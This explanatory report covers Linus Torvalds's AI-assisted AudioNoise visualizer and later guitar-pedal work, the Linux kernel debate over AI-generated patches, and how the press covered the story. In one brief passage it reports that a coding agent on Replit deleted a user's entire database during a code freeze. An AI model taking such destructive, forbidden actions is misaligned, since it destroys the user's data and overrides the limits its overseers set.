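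The best evidence that Torvalds didn't read the AI's code is that he himself called the work vibe coding. He had talked about vibe coding in public two months earlier, so he knew the term, and his joke about removing himself from the process fits it. But many people use the term loosely, he qualified it with "basically", and an experienced programmer might well have glanced through the code out of curiosity.

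Sanfilippo's strict definition of vibe coding, which leaves the user almost no part in the process, is harder to meet, and the visualizer probably doesn't meet it. Torvalds's first version had already settled part of the design, and any specific instruction about how to fix a feature would also count as taking part. Sanfilippo's looser wording, about a lack of understanding, partly fits, because Torvalds understood what the program was supposed to draw but probably understood less of how the Python drew it.

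The Russian site Linux.org.ru defines vibe coding more broadly in a news item on its page *Linus Torvalds*. Under its definition, the developer relies on an AI assistant instead of writing code from scratch, describes the task in ordinary language, and may edit the result before accepting it. The site's example is a request for a chart of an audio signal, which is close to what Torvalds wanted. The visualizer fits this definition, but so would most AI-assisted programming, including the work of someone who checks and corrects every line. The site also gives "pair programming with AI" as another name for it. The definition therefore doesn't help determine whether Torvalds read the code.

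## Did it contradict what Torvalds had said about AI coding?

AudioNoise did not contradict what Torvalds had said about AI coding, though it showed that he had gone from ignoring AI tools to using one. Before January 2026 he complained mostly about hype. His one serious objection to vibe coding was that someone has to maintain the code, which hardly applied to a viewing tool he had made for himself.

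### The 2024 remarks

On 17 April 2024, at a conference in Seattle, Torvalds held one of his regular on-stage conversations with Dirk Hohndel, a former kernel contributor. When Hohndel raised the idea that AI would put an end to programmers, Torvalds said "I hate the hype". But he found the technology interesting and hoped it would make kernel bugs easier to catch, as Brockmeier (2024) reported in *Linus and Dirk chat about AI, XZ, hardware, and more*. "Making the tools smarter is not a bad thing," he said, and advised people to wait and see.

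His best-known remark came that autumn in Vienna, where he told an interviewer that AI was "90% marketing and 10% reality". He was dismissing the industry's claims more than the technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds reckons AI is '90% marketing and 10% reality'* (2024), he said in the same interview that AI was going to change the world. He would "basically ignore" it for the time being because he thought the industry around it was in a very bad position. He expected it to take five years to see what people used AI for in everyday work.

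### Seoul, November 2025

Torvalds gave his opinion of vibe coding in another conversation with Hohndel, in Seoul, the month Google released Antigravity. Gizmodo's *Linus Torvalds Is Sort of Okay With Vibe Coding, Actually* quotes him calling it "a horrible, horrible idea from a maintenance standpoint" for anyone trying to make a product. He also scoffed at people who hoped to build billion-dollar companies on it. But he thought it was a great way for new people to get excited about computers and do things with them that they otherwise couldn't, so he was "fairly positive about this all".

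Torvalds began as a boy by typing in programs from printed magazines, and he argued that computing has become far more complex since then, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds gives approval to "vibe coding"*. He also compared AI to compilers, which translate a language such as C into instructions for the processor. Compilers freed people from writing those instructions by hand and made them much more productive, but "didn't make programmers go away".

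TechRadar adds that Torvalds was not using or testing AI coding tools himself. This is probably true, but the article paraphrases him and relies on a report in The Register. The sentence is also about developers who try such tools on the kernel, so he may have meant only kernel work. The README gives some support to the broader reading, that he used no AI coding tools at all, since he started the visualizer with his "typical" web searches and turned to Antigravity only later. Someone who already used AI for small scripts would probably have started with it. If he had not used any such tool when he spoke in Seoul, he first tried one in the two months before AudioNoise appeared.

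### Tokyo, December 2025

A month later Torvalds and Hohndel talked again in Tokyo, a conversation covered in the *Weekly Edition for December 25, 2025* (2025) of LWN, a news site that follows kernel development. Torvalds said that large language models (LLMs) were not yet very interesting for writing kernel code. He was more interested in using them for maintenance, such as checking patches (proposed code changes) for mistakes. He estimated that compilers had made development 1,000 times faster and that AI might make it another ten times faster, which he did not consider a revolution.

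In LWN's account, Torvalds's remark about AI coding was about the kernel and the tools as they were then, so it would not apply to a Python script for a hobby. TechRadar's *Even AI skeptic Linus Torvalds is getting involved in vibe coding*, published after AudioNoise appeared, gives a broader version in which he said he was "much less interested" in AI for writing code of any kind. That would make AudioNoise look like a change of mind within weeks.

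His preference also reflects his job. Torvalds told Hohndel that he no longer writes code for the kernel and mostly merges other people's. Every nine or ten weeks, he spends two weeks merging about 12,000 commits. A tool that finds mistakes in those commits would help him far more than one that writes more code for someone to check.

Torvalds was enthusiastic about such tools on 10 December, at the annual meeting of a small group of senior kernel maintainers, also in Tokyo. He complained that they were spending too much time on LLM-written code, which was still rare in the kernel, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025). He called one AI review "stunning" because it had found every problem he had found in a patch, and a few more. Another maintainer, Jens Axboe, had given three human reviewers a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition in a test. All three missed it, but an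 AI tool found it.

Torvalds expected LLMs to write kernel code eventually, and thought the project would then need automated review to keep up. LWN's reporter warned against relying on commercial AI services, since the kernel developers had suddenly lost access to a proprietary tool, BitKeeper, 20 years earlier. Torvalds called this a "non-argument", saying the developers would be back where they were if the AI tools disappeared.

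### The message about "AI slop"

The maintainers also discussed whether contributors should have to say when they had used AI. Torvalds wanted to encourage disclosure without hard rules about how to do it. Ted Ts'o, another maintainer, pointed out that some people might lie.

On 6 January 2026 Dave Hansen, a kernel developer at Intel, posted a third draft of guidelines for "tool-generated content". Contributors would have to understand everything they submitted. The draft also asked them to disclose which tools they had used and which parts of the patch those tools had affected. If a few short prompts had produced most of the code, it asked them to include the prompts. The draft also covered older tools, such as checkpatch, a script that checks patches and can suggest fixes, and Coccinelle, which makes the same change in many places. It exempted tools that only correct spelling or reformat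 code.

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, thought this was too mild. Stoakes (2026) argued on the kernel mailing list that LLMs are unlike earlier tools because a person with no expertise can use one to produce a whole patch and submit it. Reviewers have no extra time to check these patches. This is a particular risk in his part of the kernel, because maintainers there merge patches unless a reviewer objects. He wanted the guidelines to say that LLMs allow people to submit patches without expertise, and that maintainers may reject out of hand anything they suspect is "AI slop", meaning poor-quality AI-generated material that people pass on unchecked.

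Hansen (2026) replied that the existing rules seemed to be working, although that "could change any day" if someone produced a better tool for flooding maintainers with patches. In a message dated 7 January, the day he merged the antigravity branch into AudioNoise, Torvalds (2026) wrote more bluntly that there was "*zero* point in talking about AI slop". People who send slop will not label it, so a rule about labelled patches would miss them. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote, and anyone who thought it would solve the slop problem was naive or wanted to make a statement.

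His second reason was that he did not want the kernel's documentation to side with either the people who thought AI would be disastrous or those who thought it would revolutionise software engineering. He wanted it to treat AI as "just a tool".

In this message, Torvalds was arguing against a special warning about AI that Stoakes had asked for. FAUN.dev's *Linus Torvalds draws a line on AI in the Linux kernel* contrasts the message with AudioNoise, as if he had restricted AI at work and then embraced it at home. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* more accurately places him among the people who are tired of the debate about AI rather than of AI itself. By July he was describing Linux as "not one of those anti-AI projects", in a message that Willison quotes.

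Stoakes was not opposed to AI in general either. In his answer the next day, he said he was optimistic about AI for code review. He did not expect a document to stop slop, but he wanted one that maintainers could cite when rejecting patches. He also worried that the technology press would "gleefully report" that the kernel now accepted AI patches, leading to a flood of them.

Torvalds had not dealt with the first of these purposes. He was right that a rule cannot make dishonest people label their patches, but a maintainer who suspects slop can use a written rule even if the sender hasn't labeled the patch. In a message that Stoakes quoted in his reply, Hohndel suggested that the two men disagreed because Torvalds was thinking about what an LLM does when it writes code, while Stoakes was thinking about its effect on ordinary maintainers. Hohndel doubted that Torvalds ever saw how much garbage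 other maintainers receive, because Torvalds ignores GitHub proposals and takes only merge requests sent directly to him.

Stoakes then reworded his addition to cover all tools. Steven Rostedt, another maintainer, had worried that the document was becoming too focused on AI, but he liked the new wording (Rostedt, 2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* now lets maintainers reject work without detailed review if the sender cannot defend it, and does not use the word "slop".

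### Who has to maintain the code?

Torvalds's remarks suggest that whether vibe coding is acceptable depends on who will have to maintain the code and what happens if it fails, though he did not state this as a general rule.

The kernel is an extreme case on both counts. Under its "no regressions" rule, an update must not break programs that worked before. Torvalds explained in Tokyo that developers sometimes discover such a break only long afterwards, when other programs have come to rely on the new behaviour. Undoing the change would then break the newer programs, but leaving it would keep the older ones broken. Developers cannot simply tell users to update their software, because much of it depends on old code that nobody maintains. A mistake that someone could have caught in a few minutes of reading may therefore stay in the kernel for years.

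When a bug turns up, someone has to take responsibility for it. Torvalds told Hohndel that he doesn't get upset about mistakes, but that he gets really mad at developers who won't acknowledge problems in their code. A person who vibe-codes a patch may be willing to take responsibility for a bug but unable to explain it because they never read the code. The maintainer then has to work out what the code does and why, which can take longer than writing it.

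None of this matters much for the visualizer. No other program depended on it, and Torvalds could have it fixed or delete it whenever he liked. Other people could download the script, but he explained in the README how he had made it.

But if a pedal manufacturer used the same script to test equipment before shipping, customers would suffer from its mistakes, and an employee who had never read the code would have to fix it. In Seoul, Torvalds called this situation horrible.

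By the same reasoning, AI-written code could be acceptable even in the kernel if a competent person had read it, tested it and agreed to take responsibility for it. That would be AI-assisted programming rather than vibe coding. Similarly, the maintainers had broadly agreed in December that a human must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome.

### The case that there was a tension

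A critic could say that Torvalds was making an exception for himself. He had recommended vibe coding to newcomers, but he had been programming for decades. He had said he would ignore AI until its everyday uses became clear, which he expected to take five years, and he was using it little more than a year later. He had also just told an audience in Tokyo that he cared more about AI for maintaining code than for writing it, yet he used it to write the visualizer.

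Most of the apparent contradictions are easy to explain. Torvalds recommended vibe coding to newcomers because it lets people do things they couldn't otherwise do, and he was nearly a newcomer to Python. He could probably have finished the visualizer without AI, but more slowly. He could also be less interested in one use of AI and still try it. He did change his habits after 2024, but he had said only that he was ignoring AI "right now", and coding agents improved a great deal in the meantime.

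Stoakes's worry about publicity is harder to dismiss. Torvalds published the README about a day after Stoakes had warned that careless headlines could bring in a flood of AI patches. The visualizer made no work for other maintainers, but news that the creator of Linux was vibe coding might encourage people to send such patches, even though Torvalds had clearly labelled the project a toy. It would be hard to establish whether it did, since people who send slop rarely explain where they got the idea.

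Torvalds's argument about maintenance also supports Stoakes's position on the mailing list. If the people who have to look after the code should decide how much risk to take, then maintainers who were already receiving more slop had a good reason to ask for a rule they could cite. The main tension, which would have existed even if Torvalds had written the whole visualizer himself, is therefore between what he said in Seoul about maintenance and how quickly he dismissed a maintainer's request in January.

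## How did the press and other programmers read it, and was the coverage accurate?

The press correctly reported that AudioNoise was a hobby project and that Torvalds had not used AI on Linux or Git. Most of the mistakes concerned details, such as when he started using AI on the project and what the program does. Several headlines also made one small experiment sound like a lasting change of habit. TechRadar made the most serious mistake, crediting Torvalds with a warm endorsement of AI that Salvatore Sanfilippo had written.

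Journalists had little source material. The README has three sentences on the AI's part, and TechRadar, Heise, It's FOSS and TechSpot quote nothing else from Torvalds about it. A forum user called unpossum traced one article back to that README passage, copied the passage for other readers and called the article a "waste of electrons". Some outlets also relied on other outlets' reports. It's FOSS names the Linux news site Phoronix as its source, and TechRadar names Ars Technica.

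### Bold headlines, cautious articles

Ars Technica's headline had Torvalds "trying his hand" at vibe coding, which is a fair description of a single script. Steven Vaughan-Nichols made a stronger claim in ZDNet. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Even Linus Torvalds Is Vibe Coding Now* (2026), he wrote that Torvalds had become "the highest-profile programmer yet to adopt" the practice, though Vaughan-Nichols also called AudioNoise trivial. One Slashdot reader called the claim a lie because trying something out on a trivial project is not adopting it. "Lie" is too harsh, since "adopt" can simply mean "take up", but many readers would take it to mean regular use.

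Masiero's article for Heise had a similarly bold headline, in which Torvalds "becomes a Python Vibe Coder", but Masiero explains in the second sentence that Torvalds had not used the AI on the Linux kernel or Git. It's FOSS announced that he "is Using AI to Code in 2026". This was literally true, but he merged the AI's work only about a week into the year.

The Free Press Journal drew the largest conclusion, with Kanchwala writing that Torvalds's use of AI "speaks volumes on how far the technology has come". The episode shows only that an AI could write a viewing tool good enough for its one user, and Karpathy had described making throwaway programs of that kind eleven months earlier. TechSpot more cautiously suggested that the episode "may mark a subtle turning point" for programmers who still doubted AI-written code.

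Linuxiac made the opposite mistake by not mentioning AI or Antigravity. It treated the remark about vibe coding as a joke and defined the term as "an intuitive, rapid style of development", so a reader who didn't know the term would not have learned that an AI wrote the visualizer.

Vaughan-Nichols later wrote an opinion piece for The Register, which readers discussed under Slashdot's *'Just Because Linus Torvalds Vibe Codes Doesn't Mean It's a Good Idea'*. He had earlier announced the highest-profile adoption of vibe coding, and now argued that the case for it had not really changed. The two pieces are compatible, because a famous person can take something up without showing that it is wise. In the Register piece, however, he called Antigravity an LLM, when it is an editor that gives access to several LLMs. He also wrote that Torvalds was making the effects with his own pedal board design,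 but by then Torvalds had archived the hardware and was simulating the effects on a computer.

### A shortcut through unfamiliar Python

TechRadar was among the more cautious outlets. In its headline, it asked whether the episode could herald a new dawn for Linux and answered "Probably not". It wrote that Python was outside Torvalds's comfort zone and that Antigravity served less as "a creative engine" than as a shortcut, similar to productivity tools that programmers already use. It concluded that his holiday experimenting suggested "pragmatism rather than a change in philosophy".

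This is a fair reading. Torvalds gave a practical reason for using AI and made no general claim about it. His habits had changed since 2024, when he was ignoring AI, but people often start using a tool without changing their opinion of the industry that sells it. The comparison with familiar productivity tools does understate what Antigravity can do a little. Its agents can plan, write and run a whole program, while autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines.

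According to TechRadar's subheading, Torvalds said he used AI for "learning assistance", but this doesn't fit the article below it. In the README, Torvalds connects learning with the audio effects, which he made to find out how digital audio works. He used the AI to skip work in a language he hardly knew, and people usually learn less by skipping work than by struggling through it. The subheading may be based on his comments in Seoul, where he recommended vibe coding to newcomers, since the article also lists learning to code among the uses he sees for AI.

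Some of the article's wording is also looser than it looks:

- TechRadar puts the word "ok" in quotation marks as Torvalds's verdict on vibe coding for unimportant work. An earlier TechRadar article by the same writer reports much the same opinion, but does not quote him using that word.
- According to TechRadar, Torvalds said he used to copy fragments from forum threads or Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the README he mentions only Google. Searches like his often lead to Stack Overflow, so this is a reasonable guess, but TechRadar presents it as his statement.
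- TechRadar quotes him as calling AudioNoise a "silly guitar pedal related project". He called it a "repo". The change is harmless, but quotation marks should contain his words.

### A quotation from the wrong programmer

Near the end of its article, TechRadar quotes two paragraphs and attributes them to Torvalds with the words "Torvalds wrote". The passage begins "How do I feel, about all the code I wrote" and is about that code being used to train LLMs. The speaker feels great about it because he has tried all his life to make code and knowledge available to everyone. He expects LLMs to help people write better software faster and to let small teams compete with bigger companies, as open-source software did in the 1990s.

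Sanfilippo wrote all of this in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, an essay he published on his blog as antirez. Willison (2026) quoted the passage under Sanfilippo's name on 11 January, in a short post with the same title, and Ars Technica also attributed it correctly. TechRadar names Ars Technica as its source, so someone at TechRadar probably lost track of the speaker while condensing the Ars Technica article. A copy of TechRadar's article saved on 1 March 2026 still credits Torvalds and has no correction.

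TechRadar's oversight is understandable. Both men are famous for open-source software that AI companies have very likely used as training data, so either could have written the opening sentence. The two stories were also circulating together. Willison (2026) posted Torvalds's README paragraph and a link to Sanfilippo's essay on the same day.

But the passage conflicts with the rest of TechRadar's article, which opens by describing Torvalds as "much less interested in AI for writing code". After the quotation, TechRadar continues with "He noted that such systems have caught problems he missed", which Torvalds did say about AI code review. The article therefore presents two men's opinions as Torvalds's. The error also gives him a position on whether companies should train AI on other people's code, which he doesn't discuss in the README. Someone arguing about copyright could cite TechRadar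 to claim Torvalds's support.

Sanfilippo's position was much further from Torvalds's than the quoted passage suggests. He argued that, for most projects, programmers no longer had a good reason to write the code by hand, except for fun. Torvalds had said in Tokyo a few weeks earlier that LLMs were not yet very interesting for writing kernel code. But AudioNoise fits Sanfilippo's exception quite well, because Torvalds was working on the effects for pleasure and to learn.

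Sanfilippo based his argument on four jobs that he had recently finished in hours instead of weeks, by prompting an AI and looking at the code from time to time:

- He added support for UTF-8, the standard encoding for the world's writing systems, to linenoise, his library for editing text on the command line. He also built a test system that checks what the user would see on screen.
- He had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, track down occasional failures in the tests for Redis. These depended on timing, which makes such bugs hard to reproduce.
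- Claude Code wrote a 700-line C library that runs a type of small language model. It took five minutes, and the result was about 15% slower than PyTorch, the standard software for the job.
- He gave Claude Code the design document for changes he had already made to part of Redis. It reproduced the work in about 20 minutes, and he thought most of that time went on his own checking and approval of its commands.

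These are much stronger evidence of what AI could do in January 2026 than a hobbyist's viewing tool. They are still one expert's report on his own work, and in the last case he had already solved the design problem. Senal, in *Comment on Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, objected that Sanfilippo had not explained whether he got such results through specially prepared instructions, extra tools, long practice with the setup, or simply by asking. Sanfilippo names the tool and mentions the design document but doesn't show his prompts, so a reader could not easily repeat the work.

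### Did the AI start the project?

Three outlets got the order of events wrong. Phoronix opened its report by saying that AudioNoise "was started with the help of AI vibe coding", and LinuxBot reposted that opening on the forum Linux.org under the title *Linus Torvalds' Latest Open-Source Project Is AudioNoise*. Kanchwala wrote that Antigravity generated the visualizer's "initial code". TechRadar wrote that Torvalds "skipped" his usual routine of copying and adjusting examples.

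The README and commit history contradict all three. They show that Torvalds made a first version in his usual way before he turned to Antigravity. Phoronix's sentence is the least accurate because it describes the whole project, which is mostly C code that Torvalds probably wrote himself. Phoronix's headline, "Made With The Help Of Vibe Coding", was accurate.

Torvalds decided what AudioNoise was for before he used Antigravity. This order matters because an AI that starts a project can determine what the program does and how it is organised.

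Heise changed Torvalds's meaning in another way. Masiero's article appeared first in German, and in the English translation Torvalds says he knows more about analog filters, "albeit not much more", than about Python. He had written that he knows more about filters than about Python "and that's not saying much", meaning that he knows little about filters and even less about Python. Heise's version implies that he knows almost as much about Python as about filters. The quotation probably changed when it was translated into German and back.

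Masiero also reports that people credit Torvalds with the joke that "vibe" stands for "very inefficient but entertaining". He doesn't say when or where Torvalds is supposed to have made it, so it is best treated as hearsay.

### What "random" probably means

Torvalds's GitHub description of AudioNoise is "Random digital audio effects", where "random" almost certainly means "miscellaneous". It's FOSS, which shows that description in its article, turned it into the claim that AudioNoise "generates random digital audio effects", and TechRadar used almost the same words. With the added verb, a reader could think that the program invents effects by chance.

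The effects themselves support this, because an echo or a phaser follows a fixed rule and produces the same result every time from the same recording and settings. The Register's opinion piece also quotes a similar phrase, "random guitar pedal board design", for the hardware. Torvalds chose the chips on that board for stated reasons, and a board with randomly connected parts would be very unlikely to work. The name AudioNoise may have added to the confusion, because noise is technically a random signal.

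### Google's interest in the story

Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google, helped spread the news by posting a link to the repository on X on 10 January, two days before Ars Technica and the Free Press Journal published their articles. The link let people check the README, but Mohan was promoting his own product. Antigravity was new and competing for programmers who already had other AI tools, so Mohan gained valuable publicity when the creator of Linux and Git chose it, even for a toy project.

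Torvalds gave Google less of an endorsement than the publicity suggested. He named Antigravity once, without praising it or comparing it with other tools, but the Hacker News discussion was titled "Linus Torvalds Uses Google Antigravity", according to the copy on Frontpage. One commenter there complained that people accept from Google what they would condemn from OpenAI or Elon Musk. The friendly reception may have had more to do with Torvalds than with Google, and another commenter said "cynicism and hero worship" had ruined the discussion.

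### Had vibe coding become respectable?

The first commenter in the Hacker News discussion wrote, perhaps not entirely seriously, "It's official, vibe coding is legit." Someone answered that problems such as privacy and responsibility remained unsolved, and that a prototype is no evidence about them because everyone has made prototypes. The first commenter replied that programmers had all those problems before vibe coding. This is true, but AI can still make them worse because it lets people produce unread code much faster.

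Slashdot readers discussed a more informative example than AudioNoise. One wrote that the owner of a trucking company with over 100 trucks had used AI to build a system of more than 30 screens in under seven hours. The system handled information for sending trucks across the border, and the owner neither knew nor cared what programming language it was written in. Another reader replied that an acquaintance had built his own business reports, which worked but gave the wrong gross profit because he hadn't subtracted refunds.

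The first reader argued that some results are better than none, and that the owner had accepted the risk of fines at the border. That defence is reasonable if the owner notices the errors and pays for them himself, but weaker if they affect drivers or customers who never agreed to the risk. Torvalds's visualizer avoids this problem because he was its intended user, so it can't show whether vibe coding is acceptable in a business.

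Other programmers thought the enthusiasts had missed the point. On Hacker News, the commenter who said Torvalds had used AI where he lacked knowledge added that this was very different from vibe-coding a whole project. A sarcastic reply listed what sceptics had supposedly said each year, from "cute, llms can autocomplete a line correctly sometimes" in 2022 to a complaint in 2026 that AI was merely filling gaps for one of the greatest programmers of all time. Another commenter said that in 2026 LLMs could still complete a line correctly "sometimes".

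The description of AudioNoise was correct. Torvalds is a great C programmer, but he was using AI for a small job in a language he barely knew. The sarcastic commenter was also right that critics often stop being impressed by a task once AI can do it. Sanfilippo's four jobs are better evidence of how far AI had come.

### Does a famous user prove anything?

The most popular kind of comment on Slashdot was about trust. One reader would trust a programmer of Torvalds's calibre with vibe coding, but feared an imaginary Bob who decides one day that he is a software architect and gets a job writing medical software. Another replied that Bob would not be the real failure, because whoever accepts code at each stage should know where it came from. A third compared the news to people seeing a famous person patch a garden hose with duct tape and asking whether to build houses with it.

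One sceptic doubted that Torvalds was a good example, since he now works more as a technical manager than as a programmer. Others pointed out that few people have reviewed as much code as he has. That experience is much less reason to trust him if he was vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, which would mean he did not read what the AI wrote. Even then, he would be better than Bob at judging how much harm a mistake could do.

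Vaughan-Nichols argued in The Register that vibe coders can't maintain programs they don't understand. He also said that an LLM gives different results each time for the same prompt, and that the model itself may be replaced within two weeks. A Slashdot reader joked that the same happens when he hands written tasks to his engineers. The objection about changing results applies mainly to people who keep regenerating a program from its prompts. Torvalds saved the visualizer's code in Git, so it stays the same until somebody changes it.

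The Register piece also gave more serious examples. Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Craig McLuckie, head of the software company Stacklok, said that when his company labelled a task as suitable for new contributors, low-quality vibe-coded submissions flooded in within 24 hours and took time away from real work. Stoakes feared the same kind of flood for the kernel, and the fact that a small script works for its author doesn't address that concern.

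### Objections that have nothing to do with usefulness

Some programmers object to AI tools even when the tools work. They argue that companies trained the models on other people's writing and code without permission, that the data centres use too much energy, or that employers will use AI to cut jobs. Whether Torvalds got a good visualizer matters little to them, although they may worry that his example makes the tools seem normal.

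One reply about energy is that a graphics card at full power uses as much electricity running a video game as running a language model. This is true of a model on the user's own computer, but Antigravity's models ran in data centres, and the comparison leaves out the energy used for training. Another reply, about copyright, is that a company can make up for training on everyone's work by releasing the model for everyone to use. Of the models Antigravity offered at launch, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS was released this way, and Torvalds more likely used Gemini.

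McQuaid (2026), a programmer who praised Sanfilippo's essay as "nuanced", wrote that people who call the tools useless or refuse them as unethical have "not understood how things have already changed". This is a good answer to people who think the tools are useless, but not to those who object on ethical grounds, because a tool can work very well and still depend on training data its makers should not have taken.

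Sanfilippo separated the two questions more carefully. He was happy about the use of his own code, but he feared that a few companies would control the technology, and he saw open models, especially Chinese ones, as a partial safeguard. He also worried about people who would lose their jobs, and urged readers to vote for governments willing to support them. He wrote that he did not want AI to succeed economically. But he thought refusing to use the tools would not stop any of this, and he advised programmers to test them for weeks before judging them.

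## What did AI write in the guitar-pedal project later in 2026?

By September 2026 AI had probably written most of the web app that controls Torvalds's guitar pedal, and it had helped him build one of the audio effects, a simulated speaker cabinet. Torvalds credits Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, in at least two merge commit messages, and an unnamed AI in an earlier commit. Many other GuitarPedal commit messages don't mention AI, so it is unclear who or what wrote the code in those commits.

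### The pedal returns

Torvalds had archived his hardware design by the time he published AudioNoise, but he restarted the GuitarPedal repository on 13 May 2026 with new circuit boards for a digital pedal. In *Bring in kicad design files for the rebooted guitar pedal project*, he said he was leaving out "the whole messy history" and committing only the current state.

At least some of AudioNoise's code moved into the new repository, since Torvalds noted in a later commit that the same files had been in AudioNoise. The new repository's history starts in May, so git blame can't trace a line back to January. Finding out how much code moved requires comparing the two projects' files.

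A week after the restart, Torvalds told a conference audience that anyone who wanted "a really bad guitar pedal" could now make one. Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* that Hohndel had tested an early version and thought it was "not bad". That pedal had a small screen, two knobs and two footswitches. On 4 June, Torvalds committed the first board without a screen in *Add plain MIDI-control only pedal design*.

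By September the pedal had one knob, one footswitch, three lights and seventeen effects. The count includes two copies of the tone control, so a player can put one before a distortion effect and one after it. By Torvalds's 10 September commit, *Commit DC-coupled TAC5112 design*, he had added an eighteenth effect, an imitation of the ProCo RAT distortion pedal, though the README still gave the number as seventeen.

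The player edits the effects in a browser-based app that exchanges MIDI messages with the pedal over USB. MIDI is the standard that electronic instruments use to send each other notes and control settings. The app reads a description of each effect from the pedal, including the range and unit of every setting, and builds its controls from that instead of from a built-in list. The player chooses which effects run and in what order, and can store eight such arrangements, called scenes, in the pedal.

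Each effect is off until the player selects it. Without the app, or other software that can send the same messages, a new pedal is little more than a volume control with a bypass switch and a tuner.

### The Python and JavaScript

The descriptions come from comments at the top of each effect's C file. A Python script reads the comments and generates matching C code for the pedal and JavaScript for the app. The noise gate's comment, for example, gives a level between −100 and −40 dB, with a default of −70 dB. Before this change, the code gave the default as 0, the middle position of the knob, and Torvalds had to add a separate comment explaining that this meant −70 dB.

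Torvalds wrote in his 31 May commit, *Convert effects to metadata-driven boiler plate generation*, that the Python and JavaScript was "obviously all done by AI". He did not name the model. He added that he might one day care enough to learn to write Python, but for now he was "perfectly happy just reading the end result".

In January, Torvalds did not say whether he had read the visualizer's code. If "the end result" means the scripts, which is the natural reading, then by May he still left the writing to the AI but knew what it had written, so he was no longer vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

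### The July session

On 28 July Torvalds merged 17 commits under the heading "Opus-assisted cleanups and fixes". In *Another Opus session*, Torvalds (2026) explained that he mainly wanted to make the web app more robust and easier to use. The title implies at least one earlier session. "Opus-assisted" doesn't show how he and the model divided the work.

Eleven of the commits deal with the app, mostly its menus and the dragging of effects into a new order. Three rename or rewire the switches and lights, and the other three concern the safe handling of MIDI messages on the pedal itself:

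- The pedal no longer hangs if the computer stops reading the messages it sends.
- The pedal now uses the correct code index numbers, the labels that identify the kind of message in each USB-MIDI packet.
- The main loop now handles incoming messages. Previously a callback did this, a function that runs when data arrives.

Torvalds describes a fault in how the app chose its MIDI channel. The pedal ignores certain messages unless they arrive on whichever of the 16 channels the user has chosen, but the app always sent on channel 1. It would have changed channel if it received a control change 107 message, although no version of the pedal's software had ever sent one. So on most channel settings, the app's bypass, tuner, scene and reboot commands did nothing. Changes to an effect's settings still worked because they use a type of message that the pedal accepts on any channel. To a user, this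 would look "like half the app coming loose" rather than one wrong setting. After the fix, the app reads the channel from the settings that the pedal was already sending it.

The code that handles message 107 looks like a person's or an AI's guess about how the pedal works, never tested on the pedal itself. Another commit in the session deletes two buttons that "never did anything". If AI wrote all of the app's JavaScript, as Torvalds's remark in May suggests, Opus was helping him clean up an earlier AI's code.

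### Why headphones need a cabinet

The cabinet simulation came about because Torvalds was thinking of adding a headphone jack. A pedal normally feeds a guitar amplifier, whose speaker cabinet changes the sound a good deal. With headphones there is no cabinet, so the pedal has to imitate one.

A guitar speaker reproduces a limited range of frequencies, for example 100 to 6,000 Hz, according to conference slides by Yeh (2008). Distortion adds overtones far above that range, which the speaker hardly reproduces but headphones play as a harsh "fizz". The speaker also has a main resonance, the frequency at which it responds most strongly. According to *Cabinet Filtering*, from Stanford University's computer-music centre, CCRMA, this frequency depends on the mass, springiness and damping of the moving parts, and the cabinet adds more resonances. Air trapped in a closed cabinet stiffens the cone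 and raises the main resonance to around 100 Hz or more, according to the electronics site The Valve Wizard. Recordings also depend on where the microphone is placed, because it picks up a brighter sound at the centre of the cone than near its edge.

The pedal already had a cabinet simulator. In mid-August, Torvalds's repository included it with a warning in capitals that it was "very approximate". The simulator was a chain of second-order filters. One removed sound below 75 Hz. Others boosted frequencies around 110 Hz and 2,500 Hz and slightly cut those around 400 Hz. Two low-pass filters in a row cut the treble. With the controls in the middle, the low-pass filters had a corner frequency of 4,750 Hz and reduced a 9,500 Hz overtone to about 4% of its strength.

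That is a steep cut, but Torvalds wrote in *Random cab simulation work with Opus* that "a plain low-pass filter" removed only some of the fizz and that he "didn't like it very much". He doesn't explain why it fell short. One likely reason is that much of the harshness lies below the cutoff frequency, and lowering the cutoff would have dulled the notes as well. Filters of this kind also treat loud and quiet sounds alike, unlike a real speaker. The old simulator had a control that flattened loud peaks, but it was off by default.

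### A cone that moves

In the new version, the program calculates how the speaker cone moves. An amplifier drives a speaker by sending current through the voice coil, a coil of wire attached to the cone and sitting in the gap of a magnet. The textbook equation for the cone is

acceleration = (B·i − r·v − k·x) / m

where i is the current, B the force the magnet exerts per unit of current, v the cone's velocity, r the damping, x the distance from rest, k the stiffness of the suspension and m the moving mass. For every sample, a program can work out the acceleration, use it to update the velocity, and use the velocity to update the position. Torvalds's model may have further terms, but he describes it in the README as a moving mass "integrated at the sample rate", which is this procedure.

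In a real speaker, B, r and k change. If they didn't, the calculation would be another second-order filter, and the model would gain little over the old one. Yeh lists two sources of change, a suspension that gets stiffer as the cone moves further and an uneven magnetic field. When the coil starts to leave the gap, fewer turns of wire are in the field and the speaker distorts. Makers of guitar speakers often use short coils partly because players like some of this distortion, according to Premier Guitar's *more speaker parameters explained*.

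In an invented example, a 30-gram cone on a suspension with a stiffness of 6,700 newtons per metre resonates at about 75 Hz. If a loud note pushes the cone so far that the stiffness doubles, the resonance rises to about 106 Hz. The magnet's force also weakens, which rounds off the peaks of the wave, and a fixed filter can't reproduce either effect.

The player picks one of five cabinets and sets how hard the amplifier drives it, how freely it resonates and where the microphone points. Each cabinet needs its own parameters, and Torvalds wrote that Opus "did all the approximate matching" to estimate the values for a real cabinet. He doesn't say whether the model used manufacturers' data or its general knowledge of speakers. He also doesn't say who wrote the C code, though he lists all nine commits in the merge under the heading "New cab sim with Opus".

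Torvalds thought the result sounded better, and the cabinets start to distort at different levels, as he wanted. But he doesn't play the guitar, and he warned that his notion of "sounds better" was "quite possibly complete garbage". He wrote that "somebody else would have to judge" whether the cabinets resemble real ones.

### What the test bench can catch

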